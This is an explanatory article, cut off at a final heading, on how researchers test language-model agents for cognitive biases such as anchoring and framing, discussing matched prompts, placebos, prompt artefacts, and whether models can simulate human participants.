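# Testing language-model agents for cognitive biases in simulated social settings

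## Cognitive biases, language-model agents and prompt artefacts

Cognitive-bias tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measure whether a model's judgements shift with details that should make no difference. Most of these tests are borrowed from psychology. Since about 2022, researchers have given models classic questionnaires, told them to answer as a student or a shopper, sometimes added a group of simulated colleagues, and tallied the answers as they would for human participants. Human-like biases often appear in the results, but so do effects of how the question was written, and the two can look identical in a table of percentages.

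### Two experiments on people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the field much of its vocabulary and two of its most copied experiments. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes their experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen beforehand. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this difference.

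We can call this a bias without knowing the true percentage. A wheel of fortune provides no information about the United Nations, so if the groups were otherwise alike, the wheel caused the 20-point difference between their estimates.

Another experiment in the same article does need a right answer. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The order of the factors affected the estimates, and both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

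The disease problem is the standard example of a framing effect, a change in choice when the same outcomes are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A separate group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain programme.

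Saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome, and the two gambles are also equivalent. Both programmes save 200 lives on average, and a reasonable person could prefer either the certainty or the gamble. But a 50-point swing between two descriptions of the same decision is incompatible with consistent preferences. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

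"Cognitive bias" therefore has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter, as with the wheel, or a systematic departure from a stated norm, as with the product that everyone underestimated. Neither meaning requires a view about how a language model works internally. The philosophical paper *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) keeps the term for convenience, without assuming that a model's processing is cognitive, and offers a plainer substitute: unexpected but systematic deviations from the best performance of a task.

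### Prompts, personas and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The input text is called the prompt. In a bias test, it usually contains general instructions, the scenario, the options and a required answer format.

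A setting called temperature affects how the software picks a token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it.

Sampling temperature can change the size of a measured framing effect even when the model and prompts stay the same. Suppose a hypothetical model answers the disease problem with a single token, and at temperature 1 gives the certain programme a probability of 60% under the "saved" wording and 40% under the "die" wording. Over many runs, an experimenter will measure a framing effect of about 20 points. At temperature 0.5, the shares become 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. At temperature 0, the model always picks the certain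 programme under the "saved" wording and never under the "die" wording, which looks like a framing effect of 100 points.

A language-model agent is a language model given a role, a situation and choices or actions, sometimes with memory and tools such as a web browser. The role is often a persona, an identity assigned in the prompt. In an experiment described below, the prompt described the model as a participant in a research study and listed an age of 25, a sex, an ethnicity, a country and full-time employment. A simulated social setting is a situation that includes other people, real or made up. It can be as small as one line reporting a colleague's opinion. In larger settings, the agent joins simulated participants whose answers the experimenter has written in advance, as in Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, or dozens of agents read and answer one another's messages.

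### When the prompt produces the result

A prompt artefact is a result produced by an incidental feature of the prompt or answer format rather than by the bias under test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, opens with an example. A researcher had given GPT models a set of moral dilemmas and reported human-like preferences, such as saving more lives over fewer. When Oh and Demberg then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed the models' judgements.

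Whether an effect is an artefact depends on what the test is meant to measure. Sensitivity to labels is arguably a bias in its own right, since labels should not matter, and somebody studying it would want to measure it. But the original claim was about the value of lives, and the labels have nothing to do with lives. The practical danger comes when an incidental feature varies along with the feature of interest. If an experimenter labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" in the "saved" version of the disease problem and "(A)" and "(B)" in the "die" version, the two tallies might differ a great deal without any framing effect. Lin calls such regularities "measurement phantoms". Results can also mislead when the model identifies a famous experiment from its wording and produces the textbook answer, a problem related to what psychologists call demand characteristics.

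### Three claims and what each needs

Researchers run bias tests for different reasons, and the same numbers can support one conclusion while undermining another.

Some researchers want to make claims about the model itself, for instance that its estimates drift towards numbers in the prompt. They need a matched control, meaning the same prompt with only the suspect feature changed. Others want to use the model in place of human participants, so they need human data from the same tasks, including some on which people show no bias. A company about to let an agent approve loans or buy supplies is concerned that the agent will decide badly. It needs a norm of correct choice, such as a known true value or a rule of consistency, and some idea of how large an error has to be to do damage.

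In an invented example, a city planner's agent estimates the percentage of households that own a bicycle. The true figure, from the city's records, is 40%. The experimenter runs the agent 200 times on each of three versions of the prompt: one with an irrelevant 10 before the question, one with an irrelevant 65, and one with no number. The experimenter also gives the three versions to groups of people.

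| Median estimate | After seeing 10 | No number | After seeing 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 37 | 40 | 43 |
| People | 25 | 38 | 45 |

Suppose the agent's six-point difference is well beyond what repeated runs produce by chance. The agent is then biased relative to the matched control, because an irrelevant number moves its estimates. This bias does not harm the decision if the planner only needs a figure within ten points of the truth and nearly every run delivers one. For a psychologist who hoped to simulate the city's residents, the effect is too small, because people moved by 20 points and the agent moved by less than a third of that. An agent that answered 20 in all three versions would show no anchoring effect but would be useless to the planner.

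In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published human studies, including the disease problem, and gave them to ten models. On the disease problem, the agents often preferred the certain programme under both wordings. Although a hospital would want this consistency from a planning tool, the benchmark scores it as a failure because the agents are supposed to simulate human participants.

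The human standard also varies by source. The 1981 result has a standardised effect size of 1.05, while the 1998 meta-analysis that Liu and colleagues list as supporting evidence gives 0.31. An agent could match one of these figures and still be far from the other.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, applied two of the standards to the same answers. They put sixteen questions to models of the GPT-4 generation, now several generations old, and scored each answer as rational, human-like or neither. One question, from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), has two scenarios. In the first, the participant receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the participant receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.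 In both scenarios, the certain option leaves the participant with $1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second, so that pattern scores as human-like. Taking the certain option both times scores as rational.

An agent that gambles in both scenarios is scored as neither, which is odd. Such an agent is consistent, and expected-utility theory, the norm that Bini and colleagues invoke, allows a taste for risk. Their scoring therefore requires caution as well as consistency. This is a small point about one question, but it shows that researchers need to defend a norm of correct choice before they count departures from it.

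How to interpret their main result also depends on the claim being tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were mostly rational on each of the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, and mostly human-like on five of the six questions about preferences. The human-like answers would worry an investor looking for an adviser, while the rational ones would worry a psychologist looking for a substitute for human participants.

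Claims about deployed agents often rest on a comparison with people. For example, the survey *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites a finding that models are more susceptible than humans to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. This is a reason to examine shopping agents closely, but it does not show whether nudged agents buy worse products, because human choices are not the standard for a good purchase and a nudge can favour the better option.

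### Can a model stand in for people?

The most disputed claim is that language-model agents can replace human participants. If this were true, a researcher could test a public-health message on ten thousand simulated citizens in an afternoon.

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) report a match between GPT agents and people on status quo bias, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already in place. They collected their own human data instead of relying on decades-old figures. A bot led 1,100 people through either a simple or a mentally taxing conversation, then posed one of three decisions: how to split a road-safety budget, which investment to hold, or which of two university jobs to take. The bot presented one option as the status quo to some participants, the rival option to others, and neither to a neutral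 group. After the simple conversation, 51% chose a 60/40 budget split when it was the existing policy, compared with 14% when the other split was. For the more prestigious job, the figures were 70% and 53%. The investment decision showed no significant effect.

They then built an agent for each participant from that person's demographic details and chat transcript, and asked it to make the same decision. Three decisions and two kinds of conversation gave six comparisons. People showed the bias in four of them. GPT-4.1 agents showed it in the same four and not in the other two, whether the prompt said only that the agent was a participant in a study or added that it was human and should answer naturally. Matching the two null results is more impressive, because a model that reproduced a textbook bias everywhere would have missed them. Agents told to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases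 showed a strong effect in all six.

However, the match concerns only whether an effect exists, and the sizes are often far off. On the job decision, the human effect was 0.46 after the simple conversation and 0.58 after the taxing one, on a scale that reaches about 3.14 when everyone switches. GPT-4.1's effect was about 2.8 in both cases, close to unanimity. Pilli and Nallur ran the models at temperature 0, which probably contributed, for the reason explained above. The agents also failed to capture individuals. The best configuration reached a precision of 0.685 in predicting what a given person chose, and that figure fell only slightly when random text replaced the person's side of the conversation. At the group level, precision means the share of the biases shown by agents that people also showed. GPT-4.1 scored 1.0 with either of the two neutral instructions, while the newer GPT-5 scored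 0 with the minimal one and 0.5 with the other. GPT-4.1's perfect score is based on only six comparisons.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, deny that this kind of substitution can work. They argue that training on text gives good grounds to expect sensible output for prompts that resemble the training text, but no guarantee for prompts with similar wording and a different meaning, or for situations nobody has written about. A new psychology experiment is supposed to be such a situation, because otherwise there would be little reason to run it.

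To test this, they took 30 moral scenarios on which earlier work had found near-perfect agreement between GPT-3.5 and people, and reworded each one slightly to change its meaning. In one scenario, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which was changed to "to shave him". They collected ratings from 374 people and four models on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). For this scenario, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

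The correlation between human and model ratings was at least 0.97 for every model on the original scenarios, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Ratings from CENTAUR, a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments, changed by 1.25 points, only slightly more than the 1.18 for the original Llama model.

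The results are limited evidence about the systems of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones are probably better at detecting changes such as "shave" in place of "shame". Some of the rewordings are bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito and a lift), and some of the human ratings suggest careless reading. On average, participants rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection at +1.76, on the ethical side of the scale. Many of them may have missed the changed word, as the models seem to have done. The argument about generalisation doesn't depend on any of this, but it supports only the claim that success on new material isn't guaranteed, which is weaker than showing that it can't happen.

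The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Schröder and colleagues also found excellent agreement on familiar scenarios. Pilli and Nallur used decision problems first published in 1988, and concede that their models may be matching patterns from the many copies of such problems in training data. The papers differ on whether agreement on well-known material is a reason to trust a model on unknown material.

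Broader evidence tends to support the sceptics, at least for agents built by prompting alone. Across the 12 studies that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, half of the simulated results showed no effect, or the opposite effect, where the human study had found one. Among the effects in the right direction whose sizes could be compared, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Telling the model to act as a human participant did not improve results on average, adding demographic details improved them slightly, and adding a life story as well made almost no further difference. Most of the ten models were small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better, although GPT-5's results against GPT-4.1 are a reason not to assume so.

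Realistic starting stances may improve a simulation more than a richer persona. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated opinion changes were statistically indistinguishable from human ones only when the models began from realistic stances, and that the simulation got steadily worse as the starting stances became less like human ones.

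*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of CENTAUR, argues that even a system that matched people everywhere would be at best a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people arrive at their answers. This objection matters to psychologists who want an explanation, but not to researchers who only want to predict survey results. Those researchers face a more practical objection, which Schröder and colleagues take from earlier critics. If each new use of a simulation has to be checked against human participants, researchers must still recruit the people the simulation was meant to replace.

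## Building matched scenarios for framing and anchoring

Matched scenarios are versions of one scenario that differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. To make them, the experimenter copies the prompt and changes a number or a phrase, then compares the answers. But changing a phrase often introduces other differences, which the experimenter has to notice before they affect the results.

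### An anchoring test, step by step

The city planner's agent estimates the percentage of households that own a bicycle. To test whether irrelevant numbers change its estimates, an experimenter should first choose a single trigger. Here, the trigger is a number that the agent has to compare with the percentage before estimating it.

Experimenters often combine several triggers. Tests of status quo bias, for example, tend to mix a label marking one option as the current state, a pre-filled default, and a hint that somebody recommends the option. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the three separately. Jhang told the models that a random draw had decided which option carried the label or the default, and confirmed no effect of either. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had large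 effects. A prompt that mixed all three could therefore make a model that was only following advice appear to have status quo bias.

All other text, including the answer format, should be identical in every version. The safest way to ensure this is to write it once and copy it. Anchors such as 20 and 80 are better matched than 8 and 80, which differ in length as well as size.

The experimenter then writes a control without the trigger, and a placebo condition, which contains a similar change to the text that should not trigger the bias. These are invented results, averaged over 200 runs of each version:

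| Version | Text added before the question | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 40 |
| Low anchor | A random-number generator produced 20. Is the percentage higher or lower than 20? | 34 |
| High anchor | A random-number generator produced 80. Is the percentage higher or lower than 80? | 46 |
| Low placebo | The planning office is in room 20. | 39 |
| High placebo | The planning office is in room 80. | 42 |

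The usual score is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index here is (46 − 34) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.20. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did, and negative values mean estimates moved away from the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment gives 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36, with medians in place of means. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

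The index does not use the control, but the control shows how much each anchor shifts the mean. In the table, each anchor shifts it six points from the control mean of 40. If the control mean were 45, the index would still be 0.20, but the low anchor would account for 11 of the 12 points between the two anchored means, perhaps because the agent dismissed 80 as absurd.

The control in the table is flawed because it omits the comparison question as well as the number. Asking the agent to compare before it estimates could itself change the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* (2026) describes a tighter design, in which each anchored prompt has its own control, identical except that a string of Xs with the same token count replaces the number.

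Dividing the shift in estimates by the distance between the anchors makes different pairs easier to compare, but the resulting index can still depend on the pair. A very distant anchor may shift estimates by more points yet yield a lower index, because the distance has grown proportionally more than the shift. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) therefore keeps the distance constant while varying the anchors' values. It also includes the classic question about African countries in the United Nations as a positive control, a test that should show the effect if the set-up works, but excludes it from the totals because models may have seen the original experiment in training.

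Vaccaro showed how much these choices matter by crossing nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The 2,430 combinations produced indices from below zero to above 1. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these combinations, so a single reported index is only one of many values the researcher might have obtained.

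### Room numbers as a placebo

In the invented results, the room numbers give an index of (42 − 39) ÷ 60, or 0.05. If this placebo index had been close to 0.20, the comparison question would have added almost nothing, and the agent's answers would seem to shift towards any number in its prompt.

Incidental numbers can sway people even when nobody asks them to compare anything, so a placebo effect is not necessarily a prompt artefact. Vaccaro counts incidental delivery as a way of presenting an anchor, so the same condition could be a placebo in one experiment and a treatment in another. The 0.05 might reflect a weak form of human-like anchoring or a habit of repeating digits, and we cannot tell which from the index alone.

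A few more versions of the prompt can narrow this down. If the estimates also differ between a version that says "the Oak Room" and one that says "the Elm Room", the agent is reacting to changes that don't involve numbers. The experimenter can also write the anchor as 80% and ask for the answer in households per thousand. An agent influenced by the meaning of the anchor should drift towards 800, while one that copies digits should drift towards 80.

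For many purposes, the gap between the two indices is more useful than either index alone. In the example, the comparison question adds 0.15 to the effect of merely seeing a number. A company whose agent reads invoices full of stray numbers may not need this distinction, because both effects would distort the agent's estimates.

### Anchors that carry information

A colleague's guess about bicycle ownership provides some information, but a random number does not. If a colleague says that 80% of households own a bicycle, an unsure agent should move its estimate toward 80%. An agent that trusts the colleague exactly as much as its own judgement should move halfway, which gives an anchoring index of 0.50. The same index would indicate a severe bias if the 80% came from a random-number generator.

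Jhang tested this distinction in one of the best-controlled anchoring experiments so far, describing identical numbers in two ways. The main test used 50 factual questions, each with a known positive number as its answer. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was that value divided by 1.5. Each question appeared with no anchor, with each anchor described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and with each anchor described as a figure from a reliable reference source. Every call was independent, so no answer could influence the next.

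Because the true values varied widely in size, Jhang computed the index on logarithms:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Apart from rounding, the denominator is ln(2.25), or about 0.81, for every question. If the true value is 100 and a model answers 105 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the index is about 0.12. The index for the reliable source minus the index for random numbers measures how far the model distinguishes evidence from noise.

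When the anchors were random numbers, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a mean index of about 0.95 for single estimates, so it more or less returned the anchor. The larger gpt-oss-120b had a mean index of 0.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had small indices, and the two planned tests of random anchors, on Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b, found no reliable effect. The index also depended on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20.

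These low figures do not show that larger models resist anchoring in general, because a model that can recall the height of a mountain can answer without relying on either a random number or a mistaken reference book. In trial runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini 3.8 Flash settings could already answer too many of the questions correctly, so Jhang dropped them from the planned anchoring tests.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the anchoring effect can depend sharply on what the model knows. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0. On questions about invented quantities, with about 150 items per condition, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01. People usually fall between these extremes because they combine partial knowledge with the anchor. The result for invented quantities is hard to call a bias, since the anchor may be the only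 number available to the model. Medians are more suitable than means here because, on 3 to 4% of the invented items, the model gave estimates many orders of magnitude above a tiny anchor, which would have heavily skewed a mean.

The choice of questions can therefore determine the result in advance. An experimenter can check each question by running the control many times and looking at the spread of answers. Informative questions produce a moderate spread. If the agent gives the same correct answer every time, there is almost no room for anchoring, and if it guesses wildly, almost any anchor looks useful.

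### Framing and the equivalence objection

For framing, the trigger is the description of the outcomes, and the usual score is a difference in shares:

framing score = share choosing the sure option under the gain wording − share choosing it under the loss wording

In the disease problem, the score is 72% − 22%, or 50 percentage points. A positive score means the gain wording makes the sure option more popular, as it does among people.

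A score of 0 could mean that the wording has no influence, or that the agent prefers the sure option so strongly that no wording could change its choice. Either explanation could apply to Liu and colleagues' agents, which often chose the sure option under both wordings. To find out, an experimenter can improve the gamble in both versions until the agent takes the sure option about half the time, then compare the wordings again.

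The score also assumes that the two wordings describe the same outcomes, which can reasonably be doubted. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved. On that reading, the certain programme is as good as the gamble on average, and probably better, because more people might survive. Similarly, "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die, which makes the certain programme at least as bad as the gamble. Somebody who reads the options this way and wants to save as many lives as possible would have good reason to take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second, because the two versions pose different problems.

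The original wording encourages this reading because the description of the gamble covers all 600 people, while the description of the certain programme, "200 will be saved", leaves out the other 400.

The best reply to this objection is to remove the ambiguity. Writing "exactly 200 of the 600 people will be saved" and "exactly 400 of the 600 people will die" excludes the "at least" reading without stating the other description. If the agent's choices still differ between the two wordings, the ambiguity does not explain the difference. The experimenter can also ask how many people would survive under each programme, and discard any scenario where the two wordings produce different answers. This check needs separate runs because the question would prompt the agent to convert one description into the other.

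Stating both outcomes ("200 will be saved and 400 will die") makes the description more complete but the test worse, because the agent sees both frames at once. If the framing gap disappears, the experimenter cannot tell whether ambiguity in the original wording had caused the gap or the second frame removed it.

Arithmetic questions avoid much of the dispute. In another part of the same project, Jhang described a population that was 60% group A and 40% group B. One version gave each group's success rate, the other gave each group's failure rate, and both asked for the overall probability of success. If the success rates are 55% and 25%, the answer is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 25, or 43%, whether the prompt gives those rates or the equivalent failure rates of 45% and 75%. The experimenter can measure both the gap between the versions and the error in each.

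This design has its own weaknesses. The failure version needs an extra subtraction, so a gap could come from an arithmetic error rather than from framing. Jhang's score is the absolute difference between the two answers, so a model whose answers vary by three points from run to run will show a "framing gap" even if the wording has no influence. The score therefore needs a comparison with repeated runs of the same version. The gap also depends on how the experimenter asks for the answer. Asking for weights on several candidate answers widened it by 3.88 points, although using those weights in the average changed it by less than 0.1.

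Two wordings with equivalent numbers may still suggest different situations. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which covers five models, argues that framing depends on how people understand a scenario in its context as well as on the mathematics. An experimenter who finds a gap between framings when lives are at stake should therefore test scenarios on other topics before calling it a general framing effect.

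### Thirty biases from one set of templates

A few hand-written scenarios cannot show how widely a bias extends. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues produced matched scenarios for 30 biases, chosen from a list of 188 because management research discusses them often and they could be tested on a language model. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template with gaps for the details. GPT-4o generated 200 decision scenarios, covering eight kinds of manager in each of 25 industries, and filled the gaps. Five cases for each combination of bias and scenario made 30,000 test cases.

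In one anchoring case, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control, the tested model picks the manager's allocation, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment, it first answers whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. GPT-4o filled each gap shared by the two versions once, for the control, and the software copied the text into the treatment so that both described the same campaign. The instructions also prohibited numbers in the description because numbers could have acted as additional anchors. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and found flaws in three.

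The models answered at temperature 0, using a seven-point rating scale for some questions and the eleven-point percentage scale for others. They reasoned freely first, and a second prompt extracted the chosen option. The options appeared in reverse order in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favour options in certain positions.

Malberg and colleagues scored every bias on one scale from −1 to 1 by dividing the difference between the two answers by the larger answer. Positive scores match the expected bias. For some tests, they first measured each answer's distance from a reference value. Without that step, a move from 50% to 70% scores 0.29 and a move from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, although both are 20 points. The score is therefore not an anchoring index and is not comparable to the human range of 0.3 to 0.6 for that index.

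Some of the results:

| Model | Framing | Anchoring | Mean absolute score, all 30 biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Average of the 20 models | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Random answers | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

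The averages here leave out the random baseline, which the published averages include. Framing and anchoring were among the largest effects. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that will not affect the decision, had the highest positive average, at 0.57. Conformity ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Malberg and colleagues conclude that most LLMs show a majority of the biases known in humans. The signs of the scores support this, but 17 of the 30 biases averaged within 0.16 of zero, and two were strongly negative. The disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost, averaged −0.73, the largest score in either direction. Status quo bias averaged −0.44, meaning that the models preferred change, whereas Pilli and Nallur's GPT-4.1 agents tended to prefer the status quo, as humans do. The two groups used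 different scenarios and models, so neither result establishes whether language models in general favor the status quo or change.

The column of absolute scores needs more caution than the others and is a poor way to rank models by bias. A program that picks options at random has no bias in any direction, yet it scores 0.54, higher than every real model, because the calculation removes the sign from each test result before averaging. This counts noise as bias. Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest score, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests.

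The anchoring test also lacks a placebo. Its treatment adds a question as well as a number, and an agent might change its answer because somebody asked about its intentions. A version that asked "Do you intend to allocate money for this purpose?" would have helped separate the two effects. The 87% also carries some information, since people seldom ask whether a colleague will spend more than 87% of a budget unless that is a plausible amount. When the budget has no correct answer, treating the question as a hint is not obviously a mistake.

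*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined these data with three other datasets to cover judgement, information processing, social beliefs and response habits. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on each case once with the trigger and once without. The judgement triggers shifted answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. These averages are hard to interpret because anchors above and below the control answer should push answers in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel out.

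Huang and colleagues define a bias as a departure from a computable correct answer, but for the judgement tests they count an answer as accurate if it matches the model's own control answer. This measures whether the trigger changed the answer but cannot show that either answer was right, so a model that gave the same wrong answer both times would get a perfect score.

Another part of the work used something close to a placebo to test whether a classifier could detect bias in a model's internal activity. Both versions of the prompt contained advice about reasoning, similar in length and form, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting whether advice was present. One version encouraged a mental shortcut and the other warned against it. The classifier separated them with 97.8% accuracy on average, but it may be detecting the difference in advice rather than a bias that results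 from it.

### Framing in investment prompts

Companies have begun to apply paired prompts to their own work. James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models for *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), published by CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. The prompts covered ten investment scenarios and presented the same financial information either positively or negatively. In one example, from EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), a firm was described as either keeping 77% of its clients over the year or losing 23%.

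The wording had its strongest and most consistent effects on judgements of client retention and of drawdowns, which are falls in a portfolio's value from a peak. The "at least" objection has little force here, because retention and churn are records of what has already happened and add up to 100%. However, an analyst who writes "churn" rather than "retention" may be signalling concern, so a reader could reasonably judge the same figures differently. Whether the agent is biased or is making this reasonable inference, its sensitivity to wording is a problem for an investor who wants it to assess only the figures.

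Tait and Pisaneschi also compared remedies for framing bias. Defining the bias in the prompt did little, much as general warnings failed to help on judgement tasks in Huang and colleagues' tests. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative description worked best. A separate model that detected and restructured slanted prompts helped in most cases. The balanced prompt was partly bound to succeed, because the two versions differ little once each contains both descriptions. Balancing prompts is still a useful habit for an investment firm, provided that somebody notices the slant.

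The experiment covered only one company's models. Auburn University's *testing how ai makes investment related decisions* (2026) describes a test of 48 models from several providers, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 25 investment questions. Sirmans, one of the researchers, reports framing and anchoring effects and concludes that AI "thinks like a human". Humanlike answers to paired questions are weak evidence for that, because many different processes could produce them.

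### When one changed fact changes others

Even an exact copy of a prompt may not keep the situation fixed. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem in a shopping experiment. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, gave it a product and a price, and asked whether it would buy the product. They tested 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, with 50 runs per combination.

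Gui and Toubia also asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy the same products at randomly drawn prices. As prices rose, fewer people said they would buy. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even excluding the price of zero.

To see why, they asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, since such things often go together in real shops. But they ruin the experiment, because the researcher meant to change only the stated price and the model answered as if other facts had changed too.

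With human participants, random assignment prevents the price shown from being systematically related to their past purchases. Those purchases happened before the experiment, so the price cannot alter them. A language model, however, constructs the customer and the shop from the prompt, including the price, so changing the price may also change what the model assumes about them.

The prompt does not specify whether the model should estimate P(purchase | do(price)) or P(purchase | price). The first is the probability of a purchase when somebody sets the price independently of everything else. The second is the probability when the price happens to be at that level, along with whatever usually accompanies it. If the two probabilities differ, even a perfect model must get one of them wrong. Gui and Toubia conclude that better models alone will not solve the problem.

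One solution is to state the missing facts in the prompt. Adding demographic details improved the results on average, but mentioning a fixed competing price made the competitor far too important. In the Coca-Cola example, simulated customers bought the drink whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never otherwise, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In a separate test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30, and the error first fell and then rose.

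Their preferred remedy is to state the manipulation openly. They revised the prompt to explain that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the draw. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in predicted purchase rates fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Across models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, the improvement ranged from 1% to more than 60%. The revised prompt also helped models they had fine-tuned on human answers, especially when the training data included irrelevant Amazon purchases. In that case, the error was 0.233 with the original prompt throughout and 0.120 with the revised one.

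However, the two prompts are not a matched pair. The original prompt told the model to be a customer, while the open prompt told it to be an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the new role. An expert prompt without the random draw would have separated the effect of the role from that of the random draw.

The same confound can affect framing and anchoring tests. An office in room 80 suggests a bigger building than an office in room 20, and perhaps a bigger city with different transport. Experimenters can easily check for this with Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank method, by asking the agent for the city's population in separate runs and comparing the answers across room numbers. If the answers differ, the room numbers are a poor placebo.

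Telling the agent about the manipulation suits some tests better than others. In an anchoring test it is harmless and has precedent, since participants in the 1974 experiment watched the wheel spin. But it largely defeats a framing test, because an agent that knows other agents read "400 will die" where it reads "200 will be saved" has seen both descriptions.

An agent that knows the experiment's design may act on what it thinks the researcher wants, which is why experimenters normally keep the design from human participants. Disclosing the design also changes what the experiment measures. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict human purchases, which a well-informed forecaster can do well. But a company that wants to know how its purchasing agent reacts to a high price needs to watch the agent make its own decisions, using prompts like those it will receive at work, where no supplier will mention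 that the price was drawn at random.

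## Writing the roles and scenarios

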